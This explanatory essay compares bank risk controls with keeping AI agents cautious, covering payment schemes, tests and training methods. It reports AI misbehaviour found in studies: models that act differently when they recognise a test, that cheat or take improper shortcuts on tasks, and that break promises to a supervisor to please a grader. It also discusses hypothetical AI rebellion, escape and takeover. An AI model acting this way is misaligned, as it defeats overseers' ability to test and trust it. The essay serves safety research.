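However, this kind of pay changes how the agent treats the developer's money but not its attitude to its own resources, so the protection against rebellion survives. The developer can also use the same method to produce a different attitude, for example by subtracting harm to others from G before calculating the pay. Bank shareholders could in principle ask for the same from their managers, but limited liability gives them a reason not to. The pressure on an AI agent to take tail risks therefore depends on what its developer rewards.

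Training can also put pressure on an agent to perform, even if the agent isn't paid. Forethought notes that most training has to go into making an AI capable, and that this may teach attitudes to risk that clash with the caution developers want. Under its payment rule, ordinary training would also teach caution about money. But an AI would learn nothing about risk from tasks where the only possible rewards are for passing or failing, since every agent should maximize its chance of passing, whatever its attitude to risk. Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success in such tasks.

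### Can a developer supervise an agent better than a regulator supervises a bank?

A bank regulator has to wait for rare events. If a disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening on any trading day, the regulator would have to watch for about 3,000 trading days, or twelve years, to have a 95% chance of seeing it. By then the bank would have changed its staff and models. A developer can run 3,000 copies of an agent at once, or simulate the disaster's early signs in every run and see how the agent reacts.

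Testing can also show whether an AI stays cautious as the stakes grow. Forethought proposes training AIs on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. It reports that in early experiments on language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. Nobody could pay out such prizes, so these results are weaker evidence than a test with real money.

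Copies of an agent would also let a developer run a cleaner version of the German loan study. One copy estimates the risk of a plan after learning that a high estimate would stop it. Another copy estimates the risk of the same plan after learning that the estimate won't affect any decision. If the first copy's estimates are consistently lower, the agent is lowering its estimates so that plans can go ahead. Economists could make this comparison only because of an accident of regulation, and their two estimates came from different banks.

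However, staged events, like bank models, can cover only the situations their designers think of. If the securitization managers had designed a simulation in 2005, they might well have left out a nationwide fall in house prices.

A larger problem is that an agent may recognize the test. The Infobae news report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) says that the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a safety test of whether models respected warnings with similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the test, apparently because they often misidentified what it was meant to measure. The real-use situations matched the test only approximately.

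Recognising a test can also make a model look better than it is. In tentative experiments, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that a new Anthropic model took far fewer improper shortcuts when a line in its instructions mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line had hardly changed an earlier model's behaviour.

A regulator who knows that banks understate their risk can add a margin to the figures, but correcting the results of a test is harder when a developer doesn't know whether the test makes an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is.

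Looking inside the model helps to some extent. A regulator can read a bank's documents and question its staff but can't inspect what they believe, whereas researchers can partly translate an AI model's internal activity into readable descriptions. Anthropic used this approach and found many moments when a model treated a situation as a test and acted on that belief. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Kumari also reports, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that Anthropic warned models may recognize tests more often than researchers can detect.

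Supervisors of AI agents therefore have better tools than bank supervisors, and they can use them before anyone is hurt. But they have less reason to assume that the behavior they see in a test will continue outside it.

### When does a low risk figure need a self-interested reporter?

People or agents deliberately under-report risk only when they gain from a low figure. An AI agent can gain from one without being paid or wanting money. If permission to proceed depends on its own risk estimate, an agent that wants only to finish the user's task has a reason to call the task safe. The evidence from VaR and German loans applies only to agents that gain from a low estimate, so a developer can avoid the problem by getting the estimate from a separate model with no stake in the task.

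A separate model doesn't remove every bias, though, because bias can arise without dishonesty. Behn and colleagues consider the winner's curse as an explanation for the German figures. If several banks honestly estimate a firm's risk, the most optimistic one tends to offer the best terms and win the loan, so its estimate ends up in the records. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the figures, because of the interest rates that banks charged.

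An agent that chooses among its own plans can make the same mistake. Suppose it draws up ten plans, each with a true 1% chance of disaster. Its estimate for each plan is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, so its estimates are right on average. If it picks the plan with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be half the true risk in all but one case in 1,024. A fresh estimate of the chosen plan's risk would remove the bias if its errors were independent of those in the first estimate.

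Behn and colleagues also doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by supplying the risk models themselves, because banks would learn which loans' risks a model underestimates and make more of those loans. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. It can happen even when risks are reported honestly, because the bank still chooses which loans to make. An AI agent could exploit a separate safety model in the same way if it searches for plans the model will approve, because the search favours plans whose dangers the model misses. The developer can make this harder by keeping some checks out of the agent's reach and comparing approved plans with what later happens.

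People can misjudge risk even when nobody is reporting dishonestly or optimizing for the measure. The securitization managers, for example, weren't reporting to a regulator when they bought their houses. A second opinion corrects such a mistake only if it comes from someone who doesn't share it, and two AI models trained on much the same data may well share it.

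## Does it matter that a bank is not a trained optimizer?

Yes, because training could make an AI agent either easier or harder to keep cautious than a bank. A bank mostly restrains people who would rather take more risk, whereas training might make an AI agent prefer caution. But developers can't be sure what an agent learns from the rewards they choose, and the worst disasters seldom happen during training.

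A trained optimizer is a system that developers have repeatedly adjusted to raise its score. A bank's conduct comes instead from thousands of employees, its internal rules and its competition with other banks, and no one person chose its goal.

### Limits on people and preferences in a model

Banks typically pay traders for profit and then limit the risk they can take. The limit doesn't change what the traders want, so they still have an incentive to find profitable positions that add little to measured risk. An agent with cautious preferences has the opposite incentive. If a contract might hide a loss that the agent would bear, the agent wants to find that loss before signing.

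An AI's caution doesn't need a profit motive either. Under Forethought's proposal, an AI could care about following instructions, or about paperclips, and want money only as a means. Forethought does expect most AIs to want resources, because they help with nearly any goal and many training tasks involve acquiring some. It proposes to shape this drive because removing it may be too hard. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 gets almost no utility from money beyond the first few hundred dollars, while a trader's desire for bonuses has no obvious limit.

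Leading models already show some caution, though far less than the proposal calls for. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures the share of a gamble's average payoff that a model would give up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, this share rises from about 5% at an average payoff of $10 to about 15% at $10 million. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would also give up 5% on a coin flip for $20, valuing it at $9.50, but it would value a coin flip for $20 million at only about $69. Two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale. The larger models may be copying how people treat high stakes, in which case their caution comes from human writing and not from a developer's choice.

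### Can training on small gambles produce caution about large ones?

Risk aversion is easy to score correctly. A trainer needs only a formula to judge a choice between gambles with stated odds, whereas a grader has to understand the code to judge whether an AI followed instructions when it wrote a million lines of it. At α = 0.01, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38, so the agent should prefer a certain $40 to the flip, and the flip to a certain $5. No bank can score its traders' decisions this way, because nobody knows the true odds of a crash.

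Training can use only small stakes, so developers have to hope that caution about small sums carries over to large ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does. "Out of distribution" refers to situations unlike those in training.

The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about 8 billion parameters. In training, the model chose between gambles with prizes of up to $100, and the correct answer was whichever gamble a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would pick. They then raised the stakes by as much as 98 orders of magnitude. Models tend to respond that such sums far exceed the world economy, so the researchers instructed them in the questions to treat the money as representing a correspondingly huge quantity of resources.

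In one medium-stakes question, the model has a hypothetical $70,000 and must choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble fails, it loses everything. The second gamble is worth about $665,000 more on average, but the CARA agent chooses the first because it has a lower chance of ruin. Zhang and colleagues call the first choice "cooperate" and the second "rebel", as simplified versions of accepting a wage and attempting a takeover.

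| Training method | What the model trained on | "Cooperate" choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 worked answers | 70% |
| Tie training | 1,000 worked answers, 300 of them to questions whose best options were exactly tied | 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | 600 pairs, each with a cautious answer and one that maximized average money | 52% |
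| Activation steering | No retraining; the researchers altered the model's internal activity as it answered | 39% |

The researchers trained a separate model to score answers, and it scored cautious reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, though recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. The effects also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta, but an earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that activation steering did poorly on Qwen and Gemma. Caution about money carried over only partly to computing time, lives saved and money for a user.

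Going from 2% to 70% across such a gap is impressive, but even the best models chose to "rebel" about 30% of the time. An AI with an independent 70% chance of declining each of ten opportunities to rebel would decline all ten less than 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say the method isn't yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe. The choices were also hypothetical, with the odds written out, while an AI considering an actual rebellion would have to estimate them itself.

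Training a model on examples to be risk-averse appears to teach it partly how to answer a certain kind of quiz, since some of its caution seems to depend on how the question looks. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) hid the decision inside a larger piece of work, asked the model to act through a software tool, or replaced the numbers with words such as "likely". Two Qwen models trained with the three methods that use training examples then chose correctly only 46% to 57% of the time. Without a menu of options, models trained by these methods often put their whole budget on the gamble.

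Dhoot and colleagues wrote a description of a cautious character and trained models to behave as though they always had that description in front of them. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time when the format changed, but on two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. Descriptions of what the model is, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than rules for handling risky decisions. This is modest evidence that a preference can carry over better than a rule.

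As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer a reward now to a larger one later. If that carried over to real decisions, it would weaken a scheme that relies on future wages, and it might make an agent care less about harms that build up slowly.

### Why do rare disasters barely affect training?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the scores of the actions it tries. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates a limit of this with a small simulated model. If none of the model's available actions displays a trait, training can't make that trait more or less common, even if the trait would affect the score.

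Disasters that happen by chance pose a similar problem. Suppose an agent has a habit that causes a disaster once in a million episodes. There is an 82% chance that the disaster never happens in 200,000 training episodes, in which case the habit looks harmless. Expected shortfall doesn't help, because the agent's estimate of the average of its worst 1% of outcomes would then include only ordinary bad outcomes. Training methods that focus on a language model's worst scores, such as those Liu and colleagues describe, also depend on bad outcomes appearing in the sample.

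Even when a disaster occurs during training, the training method may discard its size. GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt the same task several times. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then pushes the model towards repeating each attempt in proportion to its adjusted score (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

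In the earlier example, the choice is between a certain 1 and a gamble that gains 1.20 but has a 0.5% chance of losing 100. If half the attempts in a group of 16 are safe and half gamble, about 96% of such groups contain no disaster, and in those each gamble gets an adjusted score of +1 and each safe choice −1. In a group with one disaster, the gambles average about −0.25. If the loss were 100 million, they would average −0.26. On balance, training therefore favours the gamble however large the loss is. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the update the same weakness as value-at-risk (VaR), because it responds to how often disasters happen and hardly at all to how bad they are. Without the division, which some versions of GRPO leave out, the size of the loss counts and training favours the safe choice.

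Developers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to happen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a sampling method that favours prompts that provoke extreme behaviour and tracks how likely those prompts are under a chosen range of inputs. The method found extreme behaviour in all ten open models tested, and in two leading models that were tested only for excessively long output. But excessive length is much easier to define in advance than an unfamiliar catastrophe.

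### What happens when the reward leaves out a harm?

VaR, expected shortfall and CARA utility depend only on the scores, so more samples don't help if the score ignores the harm. A misspecified reward, meaning a training signal that differs from what the designers want, can therefore lead to harm however cautious the agent is.

Researchers had worked out much of the theory behind Goodhart's law by 2023. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, omitting any term from a reward makes it possible to increase the reward while worsening the true outcome. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) examines how much harm results from strongly selecting for plans that score well on a flawed measure. It models the score as U = V + X, where V is a plan's true value and X is an independent error.

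The answer depends on how often the error X takes extreme values. If X follows a normal distribution, enormous errors are so rare that a plan with a very high score almost always has real value too, and stricter selection keeps improving the result. Enormous errors are much more common if X is heavy-tailed. If its tail is also sufficiently heavier than V's, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors, and as selection gets stricter, the selected plan's average value approaches that of a plan chosen at random.

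For example, suppose that the quality of plans has a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a grader scores most plans perfectly but overrates one in 1,000 by 100 to 1,000 points. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten plans, there is a 99% chance that none is overrated, and the chosen plan is then about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. If the developer picks from 10,000 plans, about ten are overrated, and the chosen plan is almost certainly the most overrated one, whose quality is average.

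Omitted tail risks can be worse than this, because the error is unlikely to be independent of the true value. Skipping a safety check raises an agent's score by saving time, but it also causes harm that the score leaves out. Selecting harder for a high score then favours plans that are worse than a random one. Selection is only a rough model of training, which has biases of its own.

Scoring choices between stated gambles has an advantage here because the trainer knows the right answer, so the error is close to zero. But nearly all of an agent's training consists of other tasks, whose graders make mistakes. Forethought points out that an AI could learn to cheat on those tasks and still be cautious about money, and recommends testing whether learning to cheat erodes the caution.

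As of late 2026, models still exploit flawed scores, though the best do so much less than others. The security startup Gray Swan gave AI agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while several other companies' models cheated in at least 10%. The low rates suggest that developers can do a lot about flaws they know of. But such a test wouldn't detect a harm that nobody has thought to score.

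### Do models learn to please the grader?

Training can also produce a model that pursues high scores for their own sake, which researchers call a reward-seeker. It builds a representation of the grader and does what it predicts will score well. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves just like a well-intentioned model.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

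A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run on 14 coding tests, by differing amounts. These results concern unreleased versions of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to replicate the finding on the open model Olmo 3, so reward-seeking doesn't seem to follow automatically from reinforcement learning.

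Recent theory suggests why some training runs might produce reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, whereas a trick for passing one type of coding test helps only on that type of test. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. Forethought recommends varied training to help caution generalize, but that variety may also encourage reward-seeking.

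Reward-seeking would remove much of the advantage that a learned preference has over an imposed limit. A model that is cautious because it expects a grader to reward caution is in the same position as a trader under a limit, and it has no reason to stay cautious once it believes nobody is scoring it. Reward-seeking may be hard to train out, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full marks. Højmark's method could test for it. A developer could teach one copy of a model that graders reward caution and another that they reward boldness, then offer both the same gambles. If the copies chose differently, the caution would depend on what the model believes graders reward.

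### Does competition train banks in a similar way?

Banks differ less from trained models if competition also selects for strategies that do well until a rare loss occurs. Nobody adjusts a bank towards a higher score, but investors move money to funds with good records, and banks promote traders who make profits. A habit that goes with high returns can spread through an industry even if nobody understands its risk. *Trait Hitchhiking* describes the equivalent in training, where a trait that merely accompanies high scores becomes more common.

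In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed how badly such selection can go. They proved that a fund manager with no skill can imitate a skilled one by selling tail risk. Suppose the interest rate is zero and investors give the manager $100. The manager sells insurance, at a fair price, against an event with a 10% chance of happening each year. If the event doesn't happen, the fund ends the year with $111.11. If it does, the fund loses everything. The average result is 0.9 × $111.11 = $100, so the manager has added nothing, but nine times out of ten can report a return of 11%.

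Suppose 500 managers do this and another 500 have real skill, which earns a reliable 5% a year. If the 500 insured events are independent, about 295 of the imitators will still have a perfect record after five years. They will have turned $100 into $169, compared with $128 for the skilled managers, so they will hold the top 295 places in the rankings. If they charge a fee of 20% of profits, each will also have collected a few dollars a year for every $100 invested.

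Foster and Young concluded that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from imitators. Delaying bonuses or reclaiming them after a loss doesn't solve the problem unless investors can also see what the managers hold. A manager can also imitate skill unintentionally. One who sincerely believed the event would never happen would produce the same record and attract the same money.

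Some of these assumptions also hold in training. A grader that looks only at the result, such as whether a program passes its tests, is like an investor who sees only returns. Training may also end before a once-in-a-million-episodes disaster occurs. In both cases, selection favours strategies with hidden tail risk, even if the model does not intend to deceive.

Other assumptions carry over less well. The fund managers Foster and Young describe can sell as much insurance as they need to match any track record, whereas an AI model can gain only what its task allows, such as the time saved by skipping a check. Developers can record everything a model does, while many funds keep their positions secret. Developers can also stage the disaster during training. Fund managers keep past fees after a collapse, but a disaster in training can lower the model's score enough to reverse what it learned,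 provided the training method takes account of the disaster's size. A disaster after release comes too late to change that model, although it may affect how developers train the next one.

AI agents most resemble banks when developers grade only their results on ordinary tasks and reward whatever scores highest. The resemblance weakens as developers inspect how the model works and test it on rare dangers.

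### Objections to relying on cautious AIs

An AI with ambitious goals might choose cautiously in training only so that developers leave those goals alone. Forethought accepts that such an AI could come through risk-aversion training with its goals unchanged. It hopes to instil caution before the model understands its situation well enough to pretend, and cites an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from 32 examples. The training also doesn't have to be exact, since an AI that still wanted paperclips would accept a wage if it had roughly the right attitude to money. Forethought says the timing argument is speculative, and it looks weaker as models get better at recognizing tests.

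Critics also worry that paying an AI produces only work that people can check. An AI could collect its wage by handing over safety research that looks convincing but is useless. Forethought suggests paying a bonus later, once people can judge the research. An AI that would accept $394 now to cooperate would need about $633 if the payment were five years away and it discounted the future at 10% a year. Thornley argues that a delayed bonus gives the AI a reason to do honest work, because it gets the bonus only if humans survive and approve of the result. That works if the AI expects people to keep today's promises in a world that advanced AI may have transformed.

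Another objection is that caution would only delay a rebellion until it was likely to succeed, whereas a bolder AI might try too early, fail and alert everyone to the danger. Thornley replies that relying on a failed early attempt means accepting a real risk that it succeeds, and that a cautious AI could supply evidence more safely. Anyone could instruct it to give $100 to a particular charity, promise not to punish it, and see whether it spent the money on something else. This test would probably persuade fewer people than a failed takeover. The critic who raised the objection still prefers risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones on balance.

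If small payments can buy an AI's cooperation, outsiders might try to buy it too. Forethought answers that a cautious AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. Just as it prefers a likely wage to a riskier rebellion, it would usually turn down even an enormous offer from someone it trusted less. Threats are harder to dismiss. One critic argues that a developer able to take away an AI's wealth is a permanent danger to the AI, which may eventually prefer to escape. Thornley replies that the AI cares almost entirely about its next $400 or so. At $10 a day, it would earn that in 40 days, and trying to escape would put that money at risk.

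An AI might also reason its way out of such extreme caution. Many risk-averse people would refuse a single favourable bet but accept a hundred independent ones, because the losses tend to average out. Banks rely on this when they lend to thousands of borrowers. An AI that expected to face many similar choices might therefore start to act as if it were risk-neutral. CARA agents are an exception, because they refuse a whole set of independent bets if they would refuse each one alone. Forethought takes this as a sign that an AI with CARA preferences would keep them after reflection, though a real model would only approximate CARA.

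A more basic objection is that an AI this cautious about resources couldn't also have good goals, since running a company or negotiating a treaty means taking risks. Thornley replies that the caution applies to the AI's own resources, and that most people are careful with their own money yet still take on difficult projects. Developers would train an AI both to have good goals and to be risk-averse, and the risk aversion would matter only if the goals turned out wrong. A critic who had raised several of these objections was much more sympathetic to risk aversion as a backup, but would still prioritize getting the goals right.

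## Would many cautious agents amplify a shock, as banks can?

Many cautious agents could amplify a shock if they react to something their own actions make worse. Banks do this through market prices. When prices fall, a bank at its risk limit has to sell, which lowers prices further and forces other banks to sell too. Agents with CARA utility would avoid part of this spiral, because losing money would not in itself make them sell. They would still take less risk when the world looked more dangerous, and in a bank run their caution could do more harm than good.

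### How reactions to risk create more risk

Endogenous risk is risk that participants in a system create through their reactions, on top of shocks from outside. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, explain it with London's Millennium Bridge, which began to wobble violently under the crowd on its opening day in June 2000. People walking at random push a bridge slightly to the left and right, and their pushes normally cancel out. But when the bridge moves, they all adjust their balance at the same moment, which pushes it further. Engineers found that the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then much faster when ten more joined.

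The same thing can happen wherever people's reactions to their surroundings change those surroundings. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, investors with about $100 billion followed "portfolio insurance" programs, which meant selling as prices fell. The market dropped about 10% in the three days before the crash. Under the programs, investors should have sold about $12 billion over that period, but they had sold only about $4 billion, so they still had a large backlog to sell when the market opened on the Monday of the crash.

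### A market of banks with VaR limits

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2011) model this idea in *Balance Sheet Capacity and Endogenous Risk*. Their banks are risk-neutral, but each bank's VaR may not exceed its capital. The limit is kσD ≤ V, where V is the bank's capital, D is the value of its risky holdings, σ is the volatility of their price, and k is larger for a stricter limit. Because the risky asset is expected to earn more than the interest rate, banks hold as much of it as the limit allows, so D = V/(kσ).

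The banks trade with outside investors, such as households and pension funds, who buy more only if the price falls. Their demand is δ(z − ln P)/σ², where P is the price, δ is their tolerance for risk, and z is the value they place on the asset. z changes at random as news arrives.

Volatility affects how much the banks can hold, their trades affect the price, and the price movements determine volatility. Banks in the model forecast correctly, so the volatility they expect has to be the volatility that results when they act on their forecast. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. If s is the volatility that news alone would cause, the condition is

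σ = s + (V/(k²δ)) × (σ + V × dσ/dV).

The first term in the last bracket comes from gains and losses on the banks' capital, and the second comes from changes in the volatility they expect.

In the paper's numerical example, s is 45%. Volatility is about 9% when the banks' capital is 80 (in the model's units), but about 67% when their capital is 14. Banks with plenty of capital absorb shocks, while banks that are short of it amplify them. If the banks have no capital, they can't trade, and volatility returns to 45%.

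### From one loss to many sales

Suppose the banks together have $10 billion of capital and $200 billion of risky assets, and the limit lets them hold $20 of assets for every dollar of capital. Bad news lowers prices by 1%. The banks lose $2 billion, which leaves $8 billion of capital, so they may now hold only $160 billion of assets and have to sell $38 billion. Assume that every $10 billion of sales lowers the price by another 0.1%, and that expected volatility doesn't change.

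| Cause of the price fall | Price fall | Capital left | Holdings allowed | Further sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The news | 1% | $8.0 billion | $160 billion | $38 billion |
| Those sales | 0.38% | $7.4 billion | $148 billion | $11.6 billion |
| The next sales | 0.12% | $7.2 billion | $144 billion | $3.2 billion |
| All later sales | 0.04% | $7.2 billion | $143 billion | $1.2 billion |

Prices fall by about 1.54% in total, of which selling accounts for 0.54 points. If outside buyers were harder to find and every $10 billion of sales lowered the price by 0.2%, twice the original impact, selling would account for about 1.66 points, more than the 1 point caused by the news. The decline from selling would roughly triple because each round of sales makes the next one larger.

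The same limits encourage banks to grow in calm times. If volatility halves, $10 billion of capital can support $400 billion of assets. A 1% fall in prices then destroys 40% of the banks' capital, up from 20%. Risk looks low at such times, partly because the banks are absorbing shocks. In simulations in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013), prices rose further and then crashed further with VaR-limited banks in the market than without them, given the same news.

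The spiral requires a price that all the banks share, banks that count a fall in that price as an immediate loss ("marking to market"), similar limits across banks, and outside buyers who take on more only at a lower price. It doesn't require limited liability or bailouts, which the model leaves out, or the flaw that lets a single VaR-limited investor run up large losses in the worst cases. Each bank obeys its limit, but its sales impose losses on all the others. The three economists, writing on VoxEU, call it a fallacy of composition to think the system must be safe if every bank is.

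In *Comment on "Endogenous and Systemic Risk"*, Mizrach (2013) doubts that the model can account for the size of the 2007–09 crisis, because the subprime market was so small. At Bear Stearns, an investment bank that collapsed in March 2008, the VaR limit seems not to have mattered until the bank began shedding assets in the summer of 2007. Mizrach thinks a fuller account would include crowded trades, opaque balance sheets and lenders who suddenly stop lending. According to *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, a VaR rule can sometimes dampen the effect of loan defaults on banks.

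### Which part of the spiral would CARA remove?

A VaR limit makes a bank sell for two reasons, which Chen (2026), in *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries*, separates. When the limit binds, a bank's new holdings divided by its old holdings equal

(new capital / old capital) × (old volatility / new volatility).

Chen calls the first ratio the capital channel and the second the volatility channel. If capital falls by 40% and volatility rises by a quarter, the bank keeps 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of its holdings. As a partial test, Chen looked at US margin debt, the money investors borrow from brokers, from 1997 to 2026. Its growth depended on its existing level about five times as strongly in volatile months as in calm ones. This is consistent with exposures shrinking in proportion to their size under stress, but Chen does not treat it as proof, because margin debt only roughly measures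 what constrained investors hold.

For a CARA agent, the capital channel disappears. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the agent ranks its options by average wealth minus α/2 times the variance of wealth. Holding D dollars of a risky asset adds D(μ − r) to the average, where μ is the asset's expected return and r is the interest rate. It also adds D²σ² to the variance. The best choice is therefore

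D = (μ − r)/(ασ²).

This formula depends on volatility but not on wealth. With α = 0.01, an expected return 4 percentage points above the interest rate and a volatility of 20%, the agent holds $100 of the asset. The table compares this agent with a VaR-limited bank that also starts with $100 of the asset.

| What changes | VaR-limited bank holds | CARA agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or wealth falls by 40% | $60 | $100 |
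| Volatility rises from 20% to 25% | $80 | $64 |
| Both | $48 | $64 |
| Both, and the expected extra return rises from 4 to 5 points | $48 | $80 |

The CARA agent reacts more strongly to volatility because its holdings depend on σ², while the bank's depend on σ. But the agent also buys more when a lower price improves the expected return, which a bank at its limit can't do. In the spiral above, a CARA agent that didn't revise its view of volatility would buy a little after the first 1% fall, to bring its holdings back to their original dollar value.

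CARA agents look more like the model's outside investors than its banks. Like CARA agents, the outside investors have demand that does not depend on their wealth, rises when the price falls, and shrinks as variance rises. If many traders were CARA agents, they would help stop a spiral that losses had started.

The volatility channel could still start its own spiral. If agents estimate volatility from recent prices, a sudden fall makes them want to hold less, and their selling makes prices swing more. Since somebody has to own the asset, its price must fall until the agents are willing to keep it. In the example, if volatility rises to 25%, the expected extra return has to reach 6.25 points before the agent will hold $100 again. The process ends there if agents recognize that their own selling caused the latest fall, but it continues if they treat that fall as new evidence of risk.

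A developer could also restore the capital channel by paying CARA agents to be almost risk-neutral with its money, as Forethought suggests, and then putting them under a VaR limit. These agents would then behave like the banks in the model.

### What takes the place of prices outside finance?

AI agents may affect each other through resources they share, such as computing power, delivery slots or a website's capacity, even though most don't trade securities. Suppose many agents run jobs on the same pool of computers. An agent that expects a long wait submits a backup copy of its job, which lengthens the queue for everyone. Let the actual wait be 2 minutes plus b times the wait agents expect, where b measures how strongly their precautions add to the queue.

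The wait matches what agents expect at 4 minutes if b is 0.5, and at 20 minutes if b is 0.9. A fault that adds 1 minute to the basic wait adds 2 minutes to the final wait in the first case and 10 in the second. If b is 1 or more, the queue keeps growing until the system runs out of capacity. But caution can also reduce a fault's effect. If agents that expect a long wait postpone work that isn't urgent, b is negative, and at b = −0.5 the same fault adds only 40 seconds.

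Computer scientists study this kind of feedback as "performative prediction", in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. They prove that repeatedly retraining a model on the data it produces leads to a stable point if ε < γ/β. ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply errors grow as the model moves away from the best one, and β measures how sensitive the training signal is to changes in the model or data. In the queue example, with squared error, the condition is that b is between −1 and 1. Narang and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend the theory to several learners that affect one another's data.

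A stable point can still be bad for the agents. If they expect a 20-minute wait and get one, they have forecast correctly, but all of them would be better off if none submitted backups. Likewise, banks in the banking model can forecast market volatility correctly and still all be worse off than they could be. Training agents to forecast more accurately therefore wouldn't remove the problem.

### Do AI agents make the same mistakes?

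Feedback is stronger when agents react in the same way at the same time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did models with higher accuracy, even when they came from different companies.

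AI models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. If the errors of every pair of n forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a million copies to only about 1.5.

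These figures partly reflect how hard the questions are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will often fail together if some questions are harder than others, so the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. That matters for explaining why models agree, but it matters less for a market or a shared queue, because a thousand agents that all fail on the same hard case do the same damage whatever the reason.

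Quiz answers are also very different from decisions under stress. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and measured the part of each trading decision that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. This part was more similar among more capable models, whether or not they came from the same company. Averaging across models, however many, could reduce its variance only from 0.021 to 0.010.

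In a simulated market, traders acting alike kept prices accurate as long as the information they shared was right. The more language models replaced random traders, the closer prices stayed to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every trader commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. This was a severe test, since all eight comments in every round repeated the same false claim and included instructions to trade on it.

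### Do they follow one another?

Agents can act alike without copying one another, but the evidence on copying is more reassuring. In a Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four language models to repeat an experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded using private hints and the record of earlier trades. The models relied on their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Other participants' trades led the models to ignore their hints in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they usually traded against the trend.

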